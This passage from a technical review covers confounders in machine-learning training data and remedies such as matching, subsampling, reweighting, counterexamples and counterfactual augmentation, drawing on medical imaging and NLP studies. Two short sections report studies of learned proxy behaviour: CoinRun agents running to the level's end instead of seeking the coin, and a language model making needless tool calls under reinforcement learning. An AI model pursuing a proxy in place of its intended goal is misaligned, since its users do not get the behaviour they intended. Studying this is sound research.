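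King and Nielsen acknowledge some limits to their objection. They accept Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorems, and they exempt weighting and stratifying by the score. They also concede that matching on the score reduces imbalance when the data start very unbalanced, although they think such data are of little use for causal inference by any method. One can also answer that the paradox is an argument against pruning too far, and that a researcher who checks the balance after each step will notice when it gets worse.

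The objection matters less for training a classifier, because the label only has to be unpredictable from the confounders across the whole dataset. If the sample is large, agreement on average achieves this, even when the two people in a pair differ. In a small sample, a flexible network may still learn the differences left by chance.

### Matching photographs

In photographs, the variables to match on are not in any table. Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, in *RealPatch*, took them from the internal representation of a pretrained network, which describes each image with up to 2,048 numbers, or features. They also turned the matching around. For each photograph of a man in CelebA, they looked for a similar photograph of a woman, so their score is the probability that the image shows a man. The procedure has four steps:

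1. Estimate the score from the features by logistic regression, and rescale it.
2. Discard images with a score close to 0 or 1, since these have few counterparts on the other side.
3. Exclude partners whose score differs by more than a set fraction of the scores' standard deviation.
4. Among the partners that remain, choose the one whose features are closest.

The score thus serves only as a caliper, and the features determine the match. Romiti and colleagues cite King and Nielsen for this preference.

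To check the balance, the researchers divided the difference between the two sides' averages on each feature by that feature's standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 is adequate. In CelebA, 348 of the 2,048 features met this standard before matching and 1,977 afterwards, but only 1,522 did when they skipped the second step. In Waterbirds, the number rose from 376 to 1,436, and 100 features remained badly unbalanced.

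The network then trained on all the images with a loss that concentrates on the worst group within each class. An additional term penalised differences between its predictions for the two images in a pair. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-group loss alone | Worst-group loss and matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, with most non-blond women removed | 55.3% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
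| Waterbirds | 66.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Two bird species at two camera traps | 75.4% | 75.5% | 76.7% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, nearly all the improvement comes from the loss, which uses the group records directly. The pairs add one or two points, which is less than the variation between runs on Waterbirds. In CelebA, the pairs usually but not always share a hair colour, so the extra term sometimes pulls together predictions that should differ.

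Matching did more in a second experiment, on photographs of people engaged in 211 activities. The researchers measured how accurately a person's gender could be predicted from the activity labels and from a trained model's predictions, where chance is 50%. In the original data, the figures were 68% and 77%. Balancing the number of men and women for each activity reduced the first figure to 54%, but the second only to 75%. Matching on image features reduced them to 55% and 69%, and lowered accuracy in recognising the activities by less. This is probably because men and women doing the same thing also differ in clothing and surroundings, and matching on image features can reduce those differences while balancing the counts does not.

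### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching after training to find out what their model relied on. They trained it on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Similar models could identify the scanner from the same images almost perfectly and often predict whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

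The researchers then built four test sets from the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without, choosing the fracture-free X-rays differently for each set. For the matched sets, they picked the nearest remaining fracture-free X-ray for each one with a fracture, using a distance that combines numerical and categorical variables.

| How the researchers chose the controls | AUC |
|---|---|
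| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The higher share of fractures in these test sets cannot explain the drop, because the random controls changed that share just as much. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed the problem.

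Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test data, so their experiment does not show whether training on matched data would have produced a better model. One-to-one matching would have left at most 1,144 of the 17,587 training images, because only 572 showed fractures. The researchers already suspect that the small number of fractures was one reason the model relied on other cues.

They repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built with X-rays from an Australian emergency department. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. Fewer variables were available for matching, but the model also differed. It was trained on twice as many examples, with four times the fracture rate, and a separate network first located the hip joint so that the classifier could process it at high resolution. A confounder adds less to a prediction when the core feature is clearly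 visible, and shrinking the Mount Sinai images to 299 × 299 pixels may have erased fine fracture lines.

### Brain scans

Matching is easy when controls are plentiful. *Opaque ontology* (Easley, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 groups of mental and neurological diagnoses in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It matched each of 5,861 patients to a different control from a pool of 31,225 people without any such diagnosis, first on sex, then age, then head movement in the scanner. Sex matched perfectly, and age and head movement did not differ significantly between patients and controls.

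Their classifier used the volumes of brain regions and could distinguish only one diagnostic group, demyelinating diseases such as multiple sclerosis, from its controls. Its accuracy for that group was 68%, with weak evidence that this was better than chance (p = 0.094). The classifier itself worked, since it separated the oldest from the youngest participants with at least 90% accuracy using structural measurements from the same kind of scan. The low accuracy after matching may mean that matching removed a shortcut, or that these diagnoses leave few traces in the scans. Testing the same classifier on random and matched controls, as in the hip study, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

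When data are scarce, balancing can do more harm than good. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) predicted drinking at age 22 from brain scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22. Sex and recruitment site both predicted binge drinking, and a model could recognise both from the scans. Subsampling removed the correlation of sex and site with drinking, but it discarded 100 to 250 participants, and the prediction of drinking was no longer statistically significant. Oversampling the smaller groups removed the correlation without discarding anyone, so the researchers used it for the main analysis.

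They attribute the lost significance to the smaller sample, which is plausible because oversampling removed the same correlations. But choosing a correction based on which results it preserves is risky, and King and Nielsen warn against it. Rane and colleagues limited the risk by comparing the corrections on one part of the data and testing the final models on another.

### Why weights can lose their effect

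The effective sample size favours reweighting over subsampling, but it is a measure for averages. A large neural network can also memorise its training examples, and then the weights matter less. Reweighted training minimises

Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. If the network can bring every ℓᵢ close to zero, the sum is close to zero for any set of weights. A network that has learned the shadow on the lung and one that goes by the hospital and memorises the exceptions can then score equally well, with or without weights.

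The usual loss for classification makes this more precise. For an example that the network already classifies correctly by a large margin m, the loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

which is the same as reducing the margin by ln w. In the two-hospital data, the rare groups have four times the weight of the common ones, and ln 4 is about 1.4. That is a substantial correction while the margins are around 2, but a negligible one when they have reached 20.

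When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, training it without a penalty on large parameters gradually approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Example weights do not affect where this boundary lies. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that networks approach it extremely slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of training steps. The effect of the weights therefore fades gradually, and a developer can preserve some of it by stopping early or penalising large parameters.

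Dropping data works differently because it removes the examples that make the shortcut useful. In the original two-hospital data, a network that predicts the label from the hospital has to memorise 400 exceptions among 2,000 images. After subsampling, there are 400 exceptions among 800 images, so using the hospital gives no advantage. Reweighting gives each exception more weight but keeps all 1,600 images whose labels the hospital predicts correctly.

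Subsampling can discard most of the training data. Cutting every group in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Training on so few is feasible partly because the networks are usually pretrained on other photographs and need few examples to adjust.

### Simple balancing since 2021

Idrissi and colleagues also observed that group records matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. A developer who selects by average accuracy on data similar to the training set will prefer the hospital rule to the shadow rule, even if training produced both. If a developer can record groups for only part of the data, it makes sense to start with the validation set.

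Later work complicated the choice of procedure. Hill and colleagues summarise a study by LaBonte and colleagues of what happens when a developer balances only the classes, which requires no records of the confounder. Dropping examples could substantially reduce worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while upsampling and upweighting could do so on CelebA and on a collection of online comments. One likely reason for the Waterbirds result is that randomly cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds also discards most of the 184 landbirds on water. Hill and colleagues attribute the results on the other two datasets to the way a full network trains on repeated or heavily weighted examples.

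Retraining only the last layer avoids much of this problem. The developer trains a network on the data as they are, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on examples the network has not seen. This assumes that the network has learned both the core feature and the shortcut, but that its last layer relies too much on the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues reported gains even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones, which was hard to explain.

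Hill and colleagues tested that finding by varying the size of the rare groups separately for each stage, from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones. Retraining produced a clear improvement in worst-group accuracy only when the second set was better balanced than the first. They conclude that the benefit comes from the balance, not from the two-stage procedure itself. The procedure is still useful, because the developer needs group records only for the smaller second set.

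Tan and colleagues compared balancing with 15 other methods on texts from two sources. In the training data, the label was four times as common in one source as in the other, almost exactly as in the two hospitals. They reversed these proportions in the test data, on which the table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Drug use in clinical notes | Deaths predicted from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
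|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Subsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The other methods averaged between 56% and 62%, and the two best of them also use balanced samples. The difference between upsampling and subsampling is smaller than the variation between runs, so these data do not show which is better. Balancing did not solve the problem, since accuracy for the worst group in the task of predicting deaths stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing.

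Equal group sizes are also not always best. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of constant size and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. For age groups in chest X-rays, the share made no difference. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained none of them. A subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data and its initial accuracy did not reliably predict whether its share would matter. The distance between subgroups in the pretrained model's internal representation was a better predictor. If the subgroups overlap there, what the model learns from one also applies to the other.

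Alloula and colleagues varied how many examples came from each subgroup, whereas balancing a confounder changes how strongly the subgroup predicts the label. Their results are therefore not evidence against using equal numbers of sick and healthy patients within each hospital. They do suggest checking whether every hospital needs to contribute the same number of images before discarding some to equalize them.

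## Adding examples that people collect or write

A developer can also balance the data by enlarging the small groups. In the two-hospital example, this requires 600 more healthy patients from A and 600 more sick patients from B. Adding examples keeps all the existing X-rays and can fill an empty group.

### Filling the small groups

The new X-rays have to come from the small groups. Adding 1,000 unselected patients from each hospital would enlarge all four groups in proportion, and the hospital would still predict the label 80% of the time. Only a fifth of the patients at hospital A are healthy, so finding 600 more healthy patients there means going through about 3,000 records. Adding 300 patients to each small group and cutting the large ones to 500 also balances the groups, with half as many new patients to find.

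Much smaller additions can be enough in principle. If the developer adds k patients to each small group, the hospital rule is right for 1,600 of 2,000 + 2k patients. Once k reaches 67, its accuracy falls below the shadow rule's 75%, and the rule with the lowest average error uses only the shadow. A real network may need more added patients, because it can also memorise the exceptions.

Filling only one of the groups does not fully remove the confounder. Suppose the developer adds 600 healthy volunteers at A, because they are easier to recruit than patients, but no sick patients at B. The best rule now uses the shadow at A but still classifies everyone at B as healthy, so it misses every sick patient there. The volunteers can also introduce a new confounder. If they were all X-rayed on a portable scanner, traces of that scanner would identify three quarters of the healthy people at A.

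Unequal groups can also be a good target. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled the core feature and the confounder as normally distributed and calculated the accuracy, averaged over the four groups, for 117,649 mixes of those groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%. They also derived a formula for the change in the mix that raises this average fastest. The formula requires an estimate of how easily a network can recognise the core feature and the confounder.

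They tested the formula from three starting mixes, chosen because its results there differed from simple balancing, and it improved accuracy faster than balancing did. On one artificial version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with oversampling to equal groups and 54.1% with the formula's mix. The figures reported for undersampling to equal groups cannot be right, because the average over the groups (77.7%) is lower than the accuracy for the worst group (83.7%).

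### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Developers who want more data often add another source without looking at the groups. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label and each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital alone and another on both, then tested both networks on new X-rays from the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

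They attribute this to the hospital shortcut, as in the study by Zech and colleagues. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so pooling the two makes the hospital predictive of pneumonia. A network can recognise the hospital from very little of an image. From only the central 8 × 8 pixels, a network could tell two of the collections from the other two 99.6% of the time.

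The pattern of errors supports this explanation. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the groups that the hospital shortcut gets right and fell on the groups it gets wrong. For most diseases, results were worse when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. Results also depended on how visible the disease was. Adding a second hospital often harmed detection of pneumonia but almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

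To balance the hospitals, Compton and colleagues dropped images without the disease from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. This improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those 45 networks also did better than a network trained on one hospital. In 26 of the other 61 comparisons, where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing reduced worst-group accuracy, probably because it discarded data.

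Dropping healthy patients also makes the disease more common in the training set, which may explain some of the improvement, because networks tend to miss rare diseases. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%. A comparison with a training set that had the same overall disease rate, but unequal rates at the two hospitals, would separate this effect from the effect of equalizing the hospitals' rates.

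### How many counterexamples are enough

A counterexample is an example on which the shortcut fails, such as a healthy patient at A. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) varied the number of counterexamples in an artificial task. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers. The label was 1 if the sequence contained a pattern, such as two identical numbers in a row, and 0 if it did not. This pattern was the core feature, and the confounder was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. In the 200,000 original training examples, the pattern and the 2 were either both present or both absent. The researchers then added up to 100,000 sequences with the 2 but not the pattern, and up to 100,000 with the pattern but not the 2.

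Small additions would have misled anyone who tested only on sequences like the added ones. With up to about 2,000 pattern-only sequences, or 1% of the data, accuracy rose on test sequences that contained the pattern but stagnated or fell on those that did not. The network was answering 1 more often without recognising the pattern any better. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a move from one rule based on the 2 to another. Accuracy rose on all types of sequences only after larger additions.

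The number of counterexamples needed also depended on how hard the core feature was to learn. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network learned it even if the training data had 10,000 sequences with both features for each sequence with only the 2. When it was two identical numbers in a row, even a ratio of one to one was often not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2 but did not reliably learn the pattern. For this feature, adding counterexamples of one type had no effect if the data had ten or fewer of the other type, much as filling only one group left a gap in the hospital example.

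Jha and colleagues used a small network and only one starting dataset size, so they could not tell whether the number of examples (2,000) or their share of the data (1%) mattered.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agent starts on the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin. Agents that had always found the coin at the right end of the level during training also ran to the right end in tests, usually ignoring a coin placed elsewhere. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and higher percentages helped further.

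Agents can also collect the coin by accident on their way to the right. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with the coin at the right end collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A success rate of almost 60% is therefore little evidence that an agent is looking for the coin.

Counterexamples do not always need to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze with cheese as the reward, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it could appear across quite a large area.

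Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They used reinforcement learning to train it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematical problems, which do not. The confounder was an instruction about how to format the answer. They varied the proportion of prompts with this instruction that were factual questions, then measured how much the instruction increased the search rate on two sets of mathematical problems.

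| Factual share of training questions with the instruction | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was strong at 80% and largely gone at 70%. But each row comes from a single training run, and the increase on DeepMath was larger at 50% than at 70%, so differences of about two points may be noise. Yang and colleagues leave open whether other cues or longer training would produce the same threshold.

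At 80%, a fifth of the questions with the instruction were counterexamples, yet the model kept using the shortcut. The reward is one likely reason why counterexamples in only 2% of levels had a much larger effect in CoinRun. An agent that misses the coin earns nothing, so every level with a moved coin discourages the shortcut. A language model that searches unnecessarily can ignore the results and still earn the full reward for a correct answer. When the researchers deducted reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, the extra searches almost disappeared.

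The results therefore do not give a percentage that would work for every task. A developer can find the right share of counterexamples by training models with several shares and testing each model on every group, including groups that received no new examples.

### Reviews rewritten by hand

A counterfactual example is an edited copy of an existing example, so ideally it differs only in what the editor meant to change, whereas a newly collected example differs in many ways. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers were told to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or changed the star rating, while others made praise sound sarcastic.

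The researchers inspected every edited review over four weeks and rejected about 2%. They kept 2,440 pairs, each with an original review and its edited version, and used 1,707 of them for training. They paid 65 cents per edit, which took roughly five minutes in the pilot studies. The whole project, including a second dataset of sentence pairs, cost $10,778.14.

The result resembles exact matching, except that an editor writes the matching example instead of the developer searching for one. If most reviews of horror films are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. Once each of these reviews is paired with a version about the same film that has the opposite label, the word no longer predicts the label. The editors do not need to know that genre is a confounder. They only need to know what makes a review positive or negative, and to change nothing else.

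Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the edited ones, or both.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on the originals did little better than guessing on the edited reviews, so it must have relied heavily on words the editors had left in place. BERT, a larger pretrained language model, lost less accuracy. Training on both types improved accuracy on both tests, but the gain on original reviews was only 2.4 percentage points, and the combined training set was twice as large. The 92.0% is also hard to interpret because the edits in the training and test sets came from the same project, so the network may have learned how these editors work.

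The sentence pairs provide clearer evidence that editing removed a shortcut. They come from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A network that was given only the second sentence of each pair classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, even though the answer should depend on both sentences. When Kaushik and colleagues trained such a network on both the original and edited pairs, it did little better than guessing.

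### What the editors leave unchanged

Editors usually change only some of the words that could reverse a label. Suppose the first sentence says two children are eating pizza, and the second says two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the second sentence. If all the editors change the verb, the numbers stay the same while the labels change, so a model can learn to ignore numbers.

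Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show this with a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed strength, plus random noise with a variance of 1. An ideal edit reverses all the core features and leaves the confounder unchanged. Each value of the confounder is then equally common with both labels in the combined data, so a linear model fitted by least squares gives it no weight. But if there are two core features and the editors reverse only the first, the second behaves exactly like the confounder, and the model gives it no weight either.

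Whether incomplete edits are better than none depends on how much of the signal they cover. Suppose the squared strengths of the core features add up to 1, the feature that editors reverse contributes a share *a* of that total, and the confounder also has a strength of 1. The error is the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and those of a model that uses every core feature and ignores the confounder, on test data where the confounder is unrelated to the label.

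Joshi and He state that incomplete edits are worse than none if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. The assumptions as given seem to lead to a lower threshold. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which is greater than 1/6 only if a is below 0.5. With either threshold, editing a minor core feature and leaving the main one unchanged does more harm than good.

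The researchers then sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained separate models on each type. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions, while the comparison model was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Each test set also contained only one type of edit, and was aligned if that type matched the training data and unaligned otherwise.

| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
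|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Word replacements | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| Insertions | 68% | 79% | 55% |
| Phrase replacements | 77% | 76% | 67% |

Training on word replacements or insertions raised accuracy by four to five percentage points on the aligned test set but lowered it on the unaligned test sets in the table. Accuracy on negations was 14 points lower after training on insertions than after training on unedited examples.

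The effect has exceptions. Phrase replacements are a broad category, and training on them slightly improved accuracy on word replacements and insertions. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Models can therefore learn more than the features the editors changed, but accuracy usually improves most on those features.

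With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI, a similar dataset from other sources, rose as the training data included more types of edit. Collecting more edits of the same type did not have this benefit. Edited SNLI examples were better training data than the same number of unedited ones only up to about 2,000 examples. When trained on the full edited dataset, BERT was about as accurate as when trained on unedited data (60.2% versus 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, was less accurate (70.0% versus 73.8%). This suggests that edited examples are less useful for models that have learned more about language in pretraining.

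The edits also strengthened an existing confounder, the association between contradictions and words such as "not". On test examples designed so that negation words would mislead a model, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on unedited data. The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes may make this worse, because inserting "not" is often the shortest way to reverse a meaning. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, found that looser, machine-made edits outperformed human-made ones in some settings.

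### Balancing too little or too much

Incomplete edits can leave some confounders in place, and Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every feature cannot solve the problem. Their first example has four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

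Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it can also remove what the model should learn. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add every combination again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens to a collection of texts if the developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and keep enough signal.

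In the hospital example, suppose each hospital has an old and a new scanner. The sick patients' X-rays come from the old scanner at A and the new one at B, and the healthy patients' X-rays come from the new scanner at A and the old one at B. Neither the hospital nor the scanner predicts the diagnosis alone, but together they reveal it, as the pairs of words do. To balance the combinations of hospital and scanner, the developer has to collect X-rays for the four missing groups. Afterwards, the shadow still predicts the diagnosis correctly 75% of the time. It would stop being predictive only if the developer also balanced the combinations that include the shadow.

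The middle point exists here because the developer can list the confounders and distinguish them from the core feature. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is stronger against automatic filters, which delete the examples that a model finds easy. An example can be easy because of a shortcut or because the core feature is clear, and these filters cannot separate the two cases. Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that larger models soon scored well on the filtered datasets. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They see this as evidence that models find ever subtler shortcuts, but the scores alone are equally consistent with the larger models having learned the task.

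Core features are also harder to separate from confounders in language. "Good" usually indicates praise, but not after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. If single words were strictly balanced, a dataset could include the one-word review "good" with a positive label only if it also included a negative review containing "good". Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model should learn a word's usual meaning and use it when the context adds no information, or else ask for clarification or decline to answer.

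They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as associations between gender and profession, because the developer does not want the model to assume the usual case there.

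## Adding generated examples, and why the generator must be told the bias

Human editors are slow, and few could edit an X-ray to show the same patient without a disease. A generator can make many such edits quickly. It can be a short program that pastes a ruler onto a photograph, a neural network that redraws an X-ray, or a language model that rewrites a sentence. In each case, someone must first define what the generator should change.

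### Pasting artefacts into photographs

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In a sample of about 4,000 photographs, a black frame surrounded the lesion in 26% of the malignant cases but only 5% of the benign ones. The researchers added more frames rather than removing the existing ones, because retouching can leave new traces. During training, they pasted a frame onto each image with probability p, regardless of its class.

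With p = 0.5, frames appear in 63% of the malignant images (26% plus half of the other 74%) and 53% of the benign ones. If the classes are equally large, the share of framed images that are malignant falls from 83% to 55%. But the absence of a frame is as informative as before. 56% of unframed images are benign both before and after pasting, because pasting reduces the number of unframed images by the same proportion in each class. Only p = 1 removes the cue completely, and then the network never sees an unframed lesion in training.

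The researchers measured how much a network relied on an artefact by pasting it onto every test image and counting the predictions that changed. They used different frames for training and testing. They repeated the experiment with ruler marks, and with glasses in a dataset of faces labelled male or female, where 11% of the men and 1% of the women wore them. The table compares p = 0 with p = 0.5. The F1 score measures accuracy, penalising both missed cases and false alarms.

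| Artefact and network | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, p = 0.5 | F1 on unmodified images, ordinary training | F1 on unmodified images, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, DenseNet | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Frame, EfficientNet | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Frame, Vision Transformer | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Ruler, Vision Transformer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |
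| Glasses, EfficientNet | 6.9% | 2.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

The method reduces reliance on the artefact. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but two of the five F1 scores in the table fell by more than seven points.

Random pasting does not require knowing which class contains the artefact more often. Earlier research had linked rulers to benign lesions, but in the new sample they were more common in malignant ones (29% against 21%). Pasting rulers into both classes at the same rate weakens either association.

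The method requires knowing about the artefact. The same sample has a category of "other" artefacts, which appear in 41% of malignant and 21% of benign images, a larger imbalance than for rulers. The researchers wrote no pasting rule for these, so these artefacts remained associated with the diagnosis. They also tested frames and rulers separately and left handling several artefacts at once to future work.

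### One X-ray in a structural causal model

Pasting suits objects that lie on top of an image. Many other changes have consequences elsewhere in the picture. For example, draining the fluid around a lung lets the lung expand. A structural causal model describes such consequences with equations. It consists of four parts:

- the variables V that the model explains, such as age, disease and lung volume
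- the noise terms U, which stand for everything else that influences each variable
- the functions F, which compute each variable from its direct causes and its noise term, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ are the direct causes
- the probability distribution P(U) of the noise.

An intervention, written do(vᵢ = a), replaces one of these functions with the fixed value a and leaves the others alone.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, use a small model of this kind for chest X-rays. Age influences whether a patient has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, and both age and effusion reduce lung volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the volume in litres is

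6 − 0.02 × age − 1 × effusion + u,

where effusion is 1 or 0. An X-ray shows a 60-year-old with an effusion and a lung volume of 4.1 litres. To produce the X-ray this patient would have had without the effusion, the generator goes through three steps:

1. Abduction recovers the noise from what is known about the patient. Without noise, the equation gives 6 − 1.2 − 1 = 3.8 litres, so u is 0.3. An encoder network also converts the image into a list of numbers that captures the rest of its appearance, such as the shape of the ribs.
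2. Action sets the effusion to 0 and disregards the function that would normally derive it from age.
3. Prediction recalculates whatever the effusion influences, with the same noise as before. The lung volume becomes 6 − 1.2 − 0 + 0.3 = 5.1 litres. The age stays at 60, because the effusion does not influence age. A decoder network then draws an X-ray from the new values and the encoded appearance.

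### What happens to the other variables

Ibrahim and colleagues call this causal conditioning and compare it with two simpler methods. One of them, deterministic conditioning, changes only the chosen variable, so the patient's lung volume would stay at 4.1 litres, as if the fluid were still compressing the lung.

Undirected conditioning uses the associations between variables but not their causal direction. After removing the effusion, it draws new values for age and lung volume that are typical of people without one. In CheXpert, the public X-ray dataset the researchers used, patients with an effusion averaged 63.1 years old and those without one averaged 58.7. Removing the effusion therefore tends to make the patient younger.

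The researchers first tested the methods on coloured digits, whose causal graph they had chosen. Causal conditioning did well whichever variable they changed. Deterministic conditioning failed when the changed variable had effects, and undirected conditioning failed when it had causes. When the researchers reversed the arrows in the model but not in the data, causal conditioning did only as well as the worse of the other two.

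On the X-rays, they changed the effusion and used a separate network to check the patient's apparent age. The age was off by an average of 9.7 years with undirected conditioning, compared with 3.8 years with causal and 3.5 with deterministic conditioning. Changing the lung volume should not change the effusion, because the effusion is the cause. But it flipped the apparent effusion in about 30% of images even with the causal and deterministic methods. So the decoder can produce images that violate the graph even when the graph is correct.

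### An imposed link between sex and effusion

To test whether generated images can remove a confounder, Ibrahim and colleagues selected training data in which sex predicted whether a patient had an effusion. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion, while a level of 0.5 meant there was no link between sex and effusion.

They then trained one generator of each type on the biased data and produced one new image for every existing one, with the proportions reversed. For example, if the data contain 900 healthy men and 100 men with an effusion, the generator adds 100 healthy men and 900 with an effusion, so each group totals 1,000. They trained a classifier on the combined images and tested it on data without the imposed link.

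They made counterfactual images by editing existing X-rays, and sampled images by having the decoder generate new X-rays from random numbers and a chosen set of variables. They also varied the share of labels available for the recorded variables from 1% to 100%, hiding the rest. The table gives the classifier's AUC for the two extremes and the average over all 21 combinations of label share and bias level.

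| Labels available | Bias level | No added images | Sampled, deterministic | Sampled, undirected | Sampled, causal | Counterfactual, deterministic | Counterfactual, undirected | Counterfactual, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.916 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 0.850 |
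| 100% | 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
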